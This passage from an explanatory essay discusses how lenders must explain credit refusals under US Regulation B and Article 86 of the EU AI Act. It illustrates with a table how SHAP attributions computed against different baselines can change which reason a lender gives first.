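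I find this convincing as an argument against letting the lender choose freely, but less so against a rule that fixes the method and the baseline in advance. Such a rule would only need to stop lenders from choosing among several explanations, not identify the one true explanation. Lenders could still choose the model, though. Most applicants also have no examiner acting for them, but if a letter cites missed payments, they at least know which record to check for mistakes.

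### What the law requires after a credit refusal

In the US, Regulation B already limits the lender's choice somewhat by requiring specific reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or, as the CFPB points out, list the key factors that hurt the applicant's credit score. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors" the lender used. The CFPB (2023) repeated that wording in a circular it has since archived, but the requirement comes from its official interpretation of the regulation, which it was still publishing in August 2026.

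The CFPB's interpretation does not require any particular method for choosing the reasons. For credit-scoring systems, it gives two acceptable examples and allows others that produce substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken either over all applicants or over those who only just passed. For a linear formula, these are SHAP scores with two different backgrounds. Suppose that applicants who just passed earn 64 on average, owe 40% and have missed one payment:

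| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −12 |
| Debt | −9 | −3 |
| Missed payments | −12 | −8 |

The main reason is missed payments in one column and income in the other, and the lender may use either. With a neural network, someone must also choose how to calculate the points for each factor. A lender that used LIME would also need to check that repeated runs gave the same main reasons, or two identical applicants could get different letters.

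The draft EU AI Act that Bordt and colleagues studied contained no general duty to explain decisions. The final Act, adopted in 2024, added one for certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 covers decisions based on such a system that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right to an explanation.

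Article 86 doesn't name a method either. An attribution might help describe the main elements of a decision, but it doesn't show the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule the score. Under the original Act, the article would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so an applicant who wants to rely on Article 86 should check the dates in the current text.
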